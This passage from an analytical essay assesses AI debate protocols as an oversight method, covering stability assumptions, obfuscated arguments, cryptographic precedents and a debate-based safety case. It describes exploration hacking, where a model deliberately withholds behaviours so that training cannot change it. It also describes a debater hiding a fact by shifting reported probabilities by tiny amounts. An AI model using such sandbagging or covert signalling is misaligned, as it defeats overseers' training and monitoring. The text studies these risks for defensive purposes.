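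Barnes wanted well-informed, well-trained human judges who engage deeply, and wanted to know whether debate gets the right answer with very high reliability. Researchers more often test whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. That takes many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. To detect an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 85%, for example, a study typically needs about 900 debates in each group. By contrast, 50 correct judgments in 50 careful debates would be good evidence of at least 94% reliability on questions of that kind. A few failures would also be informative, because researchers could read those debates and see whether obfuscation caused the errors.

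Pfau proposed a dataset to assess how often debaters can find stable arguments. Each question asks whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The debaters can see the book's proof, but the judge can't. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics doesn't settle the question, and the debaters have to argue about which proof is more natural or clearer, much as a researcher would when giving advice. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like here, which makes the dataset a demanding test. Every question also has a known answer, so researchers could score the debates without trusting the judge.

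Such a dataset would not show what happens when Alice deliberately hides an error. Guan and Hou recommend testing that with deep trees, hidden flaws and subclaims that are much harder to check than to make, but only after training works on ordinary questions, which it had not yet done for their own models.

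## Whether a narrower guarantee with more realistic assumptions is progress

Nobody has measured how often real questions and models meet the new conditions, so the case for calling the later theorems progress has to rest on an argument:

1. A theorem gives people a reason to use a system only if the system comes close to meeting the theorem's assumptions.
2. No system will come close to the unlimited computing power that the 2018 theorem assumes.
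3. Some systems and questions may meet the assumptions of the later theorems.
4. The later theorems therefore give more support for using debate than the 2018 theorem did, although they cover fewer questions.

### Assumptions that might hold

No real system meets a theorem's assumptions exactly, so the first step depends on what happens when a system falls short. Engineers can assume surfaces are frictionless because a little friction changes the result only a little. The 2018 theorem is less robust. Bob would still lose the debate about the factors of RSA-2048 if he had a thousand times as much computing power.

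The second step does not hold when a question is small enough for the debaters to search every line of play, because unlimited power would then add nothing. But doubly-efficient debate also covers those questions, so this exception does not favour the older theorem.

The third step is the weakest, because an assumption can be realistic without having been shown to hold. That gap is fairly small for doubly-efficient debate. An AI system can already go through a contract passage by passage, and its developers can see whether it finishes. They still have to find out whether people answer consistently and whether training produces honest play.

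Prover-estimator debate needs five conditions to hold: a stable argument exists, Alice finds it, she answers its subclaims accurately, Bob knows what she knows, and training leads him to good probabilities. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding, all five would hold only 33% of the time. The protocol of October 2026 removes the two conditions on Bob, which would raise the figure to 51%.

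An assumption that might hold is still more useful than one that cannot, because researchers can investigate whether it does. For example, an experiment could show that stable arguments are common in literature reviews, whereas no machine can have unlimited computing power.

The conclusion therefore follows, but it is modest, because support for debate rose from almost nothing to an amount that depends on facts nobody has established. This is a weak test of progress, so judging whether the restrictions were worthwhile requires stricter ones.

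### Five tests of partial progress

A restriction can bring researchers closer to solving a problem or merely replace the problem with an easier one. The table shows how the three main results do on five tests.

| Test | Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Prover-estimator debate (2025) | Protocol of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the condition met more often than unlimited power? | Yes, wherever debaters can write out the argument | Yes, but nobody knows how often | As in 2025, with an easier task for Bob |
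| Can anyone check it in a given case? | The argument's length, yes; the effect of noise, rarely | Only indirectly, through Alice's average reward | Yes, at every split |
| If it fails, does the user avoid a false answer? | Not if noise matters more than expected | Yes, if Bob plays well | Yes |
| Do researchers know which cases it excludes? | Yes | Partly | Yes, if human judgement is a black box |
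| Does the method help beyond those it covers? | Its model of human judgement does | Its idea of stability does | Not with long, fragile arguments |

The clearest improvement is that developers using the 2026 protocol don't have to assume stability, because Bob's sensitivity check tests for it at every split. Before a debate under the 2023 protocol for noisy answers, developers have to choose the constant *K*, which limits how far small errors can add up. They can calculate *K* for a majority vote, but they have no obvious way to do so for a long set of instructions in ordinary language. If they set it too low, Alice can slightly misstate many probabilities and win with a false answer. The 2026 protocol still requires developers to assume that the rule suits the claim and that people judge the last subclaim correctly.

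The later protocols also have the advantage of failing safely. UK AISI points out that prover-estimator debate gives no answer when a question has no stable argument, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not unsafe. This depends on users treating a loss by Alice, the prover, as no answer. If they treat it as evidence for the opposite answer, they will reject sound contracts and believe they have found flaws in them.

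In the comments on UK AISI's work, one person acknowledged in a reply that declining to answer some questions also limits what people can use an AI for. That is acceptable only if they can succeed without the missing answers, and a company whose competitors trust their AI on every question might not be able to.

The protocols do worst on the last test. The lower bound by Li and colleagues means that better rules alone cannot extend the 2026 method to fragile arguments too long for Bob to check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explored having Bob test whether Alice could know what she claims. In the primality example, he multiplies two secret primes of his own, one of which lies in a certain interval, and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether that interval contains a factor of the product. If the copy says no, as Alice says about every interval in the debate, he has caught her claiming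 knowledge she doesn't have.

A commenter objected that the copy could just say "I don't know". Bob would then have to show that his test was as hard as the original question, and according to the reply, nobody knew how to make this step work. For some problems, such as the puzzles Bitcoin miners solve, Bob can't even make a test with a known answer, because producing a puzzle together with its solution is as hard as solving one. The idea shows what a method for the excluded cases might look like, but there is no proof that it works.

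### What limits on computing power did for cryptography

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* expresses the hope that debate protocols will do for AI training what cryptographic protocols do for secure computer systems. Cryptography also offers a precedent for making a guarantee more useful by narrowing what it covers.

Shamir's 1992 theorem covered all of PSPACE but, like the first debate theorem, needed a prover with exponential computing power. Later researchers studied a more ordinary situation, in which a customer pays for an untrusted computer to run a polynomial-time program and wants to check the result in much less time. Their protocols, called doubly-efficient interactive proofs, cover far fewer problems than Shamir's theorem, but real computers can produce the proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues modelled doubly-efficient debate on these protocols.

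Other cryptographers limited the dishonest prover as well. Kilian in 1992 and Micali in 2000 assumed that this prover could not break certain cryptographic tools, such as hash functions. This gave them short proofs for every problem in NP. According to Chen and colleagues, such protocols are now widely used.

Chen and colleagues' own proofs for a single AI show how much the second limit can help. If the cheating AI has unlimited computing power, the verifier's work grows with the number of questions put to human judgement, and the number of rounds grows with the depth of the computation. If the cheating AI is limited to polynomial time, a fixed number of rounds is enough, and the verifier's work hardly depends on the number of questions.

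The precedent shows that a narrower theorem can lead to something more useful than the broad one it replaced. It also suggests patience about the enormous constants in the debate theorems, since Kilian's original method was far too slow for practical use and its successors took more than twenty years to become common.

But the analogy fails in three ways. First, a customer who outsources a program has its code, and the algebra behind many interactive proofs is applied to that code. Nobody has the code of human judgement, so the algebra can't be applied to it.

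Cryptography and debate also differ in who has to solve a hard problem. In cryptography, the cheater has to solve it and the honest party doesn't. In an obfuscated argument, the honest debater, Bob, would have to factor a large number to expose Alice's lie. Limits on computing power keep both the cheater and Bob from solving these problems, which is why they helped cryptographers and hurt debate.

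Cryptographers can also choose their problems, so they generate numbers that are hard to factor and rely on decades of failed attempts to factor such numbers quickly. Debaters have to argue whatever question they are given, and it may have no stable argument even if a thousand similar questions do. The history of cryptography is therefore a good reason not to dismiss the debate theorems for being narrow, but it is only weak evidence that debate will have the same success.

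### Christiano's worst-case standard

Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, sets a higher standard. He looks for a method of aligning AI for which nobody can tell a plausible story of egregious misalignment, such as an AI deliberately working against its developers. If someone finds such a story, he changes the method or reconsiders his assumptions. He can work with simple, extreme cases because the method is supposed to succeed even in those. He gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding a method that meets this standard.

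The primality example is an extreme case of this kind, and it was enough to refute the general guarantee for debate. By the same standard, none of the later protocols is a complete alignment strategy, because a plausible failure requires only a question on which people are systematically wrong and an AI that knows they are.

Christiano's method allows an added assumption about the world if he thinks it makes alignment possible. Stability would not qualify as a general assumption, because the long contract is a clear exception. It can still be used to decide which questions to answer.

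The standard is also more appropriate for soundness than for completeness. Soundness protects the user against a dishonest Alice, who will look for the case in which the protocol fails, so one counterexample should count heavily even if the protocol works in typical cases. Completeness determines how often the user gets an answer, and no opponent chooses which questions the user needs to ask. A protocol that never accepts a lie but answers only half of all questions could be very valuable.

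The later theorems are an improvement by this measure. Their completeness depends on the question, but the soundness of the 2026 protocol no longer depends on an average.

Christiano also expected that if the search failed, it would probably reveal "hard cases", simple situations in which egregious misalignment seems inevitable. The lower bound similarly reveals long, fragile arguments as a hard case for oversight.

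### Wentworth's charge of working where the light is

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) objects to researchers' choice of problems. He compares most of the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He argues that researchers who try a central problem often get nowhere and leave, while those who pick an easier one have results to show, so they stay and keep their funding.

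Debate is one of Wentworth's examples. He imagines two newcomers. One spends months on eliciting latent knowledge (the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows), realises she has made no headway, and moves to another field. The other works on debate, produces some small, tangible results and carries on, although Wentworth thinks this newcomer has made no progress on any likely bottleneck.

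Wentworth also lists excuses that researchers make for avoiding hard problems, one of which is to add a simplifying assumption and claim that the problem is impossible without it. The history of the stability condition looks much like this. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* added the condition, and Li and colleagues then argued that it was necessary.

However, Li and colleagues proved their claim for the black-box model and explicitly invited others to relax that model. People making an excuse would not normally prove it and suggest a way around it. The first restriction also made the theorists' work harder, because obfuscated arguments became a problem for them only when they stopped assuming unlimited computing power.

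Several commenters on *The Field of AI Alignment* disputed the charge in general. One compared it to the complaint that neural networks learned only the surface of language and so weren't progress towards real understanding. Few people still find that complaint convincing. Another noted that theorists don't agree on which parts of alignment are hard, so they can't be sure who is avoiding them.

A third commenter called the claim about debate massively overconfident, because nobody had shown that theoretical objections ruled out practical combinations of methods. Li and colleagues have since proved an impossibility result, but it does not rule them out either. Developers could still use debate for evidence, a proof checker for mathematics and full review for short contracts.

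Wentworth replied to the comparison with neural networks by asking whether a piece of work will still be relevant once someone solves the rest of the problem. The debate theorems do fairly well on this test, because they don't depend on how an AI system works inside, and because even a system successfully trained to answer honestly could make mistakes people need to catch. But if researchers learned to read an AI's beliefs and aims directly from its internal workings, much of the need for debate would disappear.

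These replies don't refute his point about selection. The theorems of 2023, 2025 and 2026 all improve the rules of the game, which is the part of the problem where proofs are possible. Whether that part is a bottleneck depends on what else a developer would need to show.

### Where the theorems fit in a full safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Marie Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI, outlines one for an AI agent that does AI research in a data centre with no outside connection. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, sends back a paper that would take people one or two weeks to produce, and is then reset. The developers have to defend four claims.

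| Claim | What debate theorems contribute | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought both debaters close to their best strategies | Good strategies of limited size exist | Whether training found them |
| With such strategies, the agent rarely gives wrong answers | Its answers match those of a full debate in which people judge every branch | Whether a full debate would reach the truth |
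| The error rate stays low during use | Nothing | Whether continued training keeps it low |
| So few errors cannot cause unacceptable harm | Nothing | Whether the agent's possible actions are limited enough |

The largest gap in the first claim is exploration hacking. Training can only reinforce a strategy that a model tries, so a model can deliberately prevent a change by never trying the behaviour that would lead to it. For example, Bob might never use an argument that exposes Alice. Both would then appear to have settled on their best strategies.

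UK AISI suggests training Bob further while keeping Alice fixed, and treating a steady reward for Alice as evidence that she was not holding back. But her reward would also stay steady if Bob were holding back. The 2026 protocol removes part of this problem because Bob follows a formula and has no strategy to discover, but Alice still has to look for stable arguments and give her true answers.

UK AISI says it does not know how to get reliable guarantees about exploration. A commenter doubted that this is a smaller problem than alignment itself. Suppose the AI knows a password that people could verify but no amount of trial and error would find. A full guarantee would have to ensure that the AI reveals the password, which comes close to ensuring that it tells people everything it knows that they can check. The sketch avoids the most extreme cases by assuming that the system is not vastly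 more capable than people.

The fourth claim assumes that the stakes are low, meaning that a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Suppose the agent takes 5,000 actions per run and 0.2% of them are wrong. It then makes ten errors per run on average, which may be tolerable if sabotaging a research project takes a hundred.

However, a limit on the average error rate still allows a dangerous pattern of errors. Over 1,000 runs, the same rate allows 10,000 wrong actions, enough to fill two entire runs. The regular resets and continued training are meant to stop the agent from coordinating its errors this way. A guarantee for each question, like the one Li and colleagues proved, addresses the risk more directly, because good behaviour in 998 runs does not make it easier to lie in the other two.

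Better debate rules cannot establish the low-stakes claim, because it depends on the security of the data centre and on what people do with the agent's papers. The claim is also false by definition in high-stakes uses, where a single error can be disastrous, and UK AISI has only early ideas for extending the argument to them.

The safety case is a conjunction, the most fragile kind of argument in the theory of debate, because all four claims have to be true. UK AISI concludes that the case "isn't that strong with current techniques" and recommends adding independent arguments, such as tests of the system's behavior or studies of its internal workings. A gap in the theorems would then matter less, because they would be one piece of evidence among several.

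### True answers and hidden aims

Even if every claim about correct answers held, an AI could still mislead people through its choice of true statements. UK AISI acknowledges that a debate about whether a paper contains false claims might miss this.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice correctly argues that it is, and she could win with many different pieces of evidence. If she also wants people to blame poor maintenance, she can choose the evidence that points that way. Nobody asked about the cause, so the protocol does not check what she implies about it.

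Holland and colleagues proved that this freedom exists in doubly-efficient debate with noisy answers. The protocol has to tolerate small errors in the probabilities Alice reports, and she can use that tolerance to signal a hidden fact. She raises every probability by a small amount *Δ* if the fact is true and lowers every one by *Δ* if it is false. The random draws then produce slightly more or fewer yes answers, which someone who reads the record can detect.

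With *K* equal to 1, she can use any *Δ* below 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. An honest Bob will almost never have grounds to object, and the probability of a yes verdict stays within about 1.4 percentage points of what it should be. The information in the record grows with *Δ*² times the number of steps, so with a shift of this size she would need roughly six million uncertain steps, ignoring constants, to reveal the fact reliably.

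This result is about how much information a record can carry. It doesn't show that a judge would notice the signal or change their mind. A debate would also have to be very long to carry even one hidden fact this way. Choosing between true arguments, as in the bridge example, could be much faster, but Holland and colleagues did not measure it in their analysis.

A partial remedy is to let Bob object to a persistent drift over the last *W* steps, even if no single report is far enough off to lose the debate. With a window of 256 steps, an Alice who shifts every report by 1/2,400 has less than a 1% chance of winning, while an honest Alice with a correct claim still wins at least 60% of the time. To catch a shift ten times smaller, the window has to be a hundred times longer.

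The judge has to check every step in the window when Bob objects. A longer debate lets Alice send the same information with smaller shifts, so the window has to grow in proportion to the debate to keep the leak constant. The number of human judgements would then grow with the length of the argument, which doubly-efficient debate was designed to avoid.
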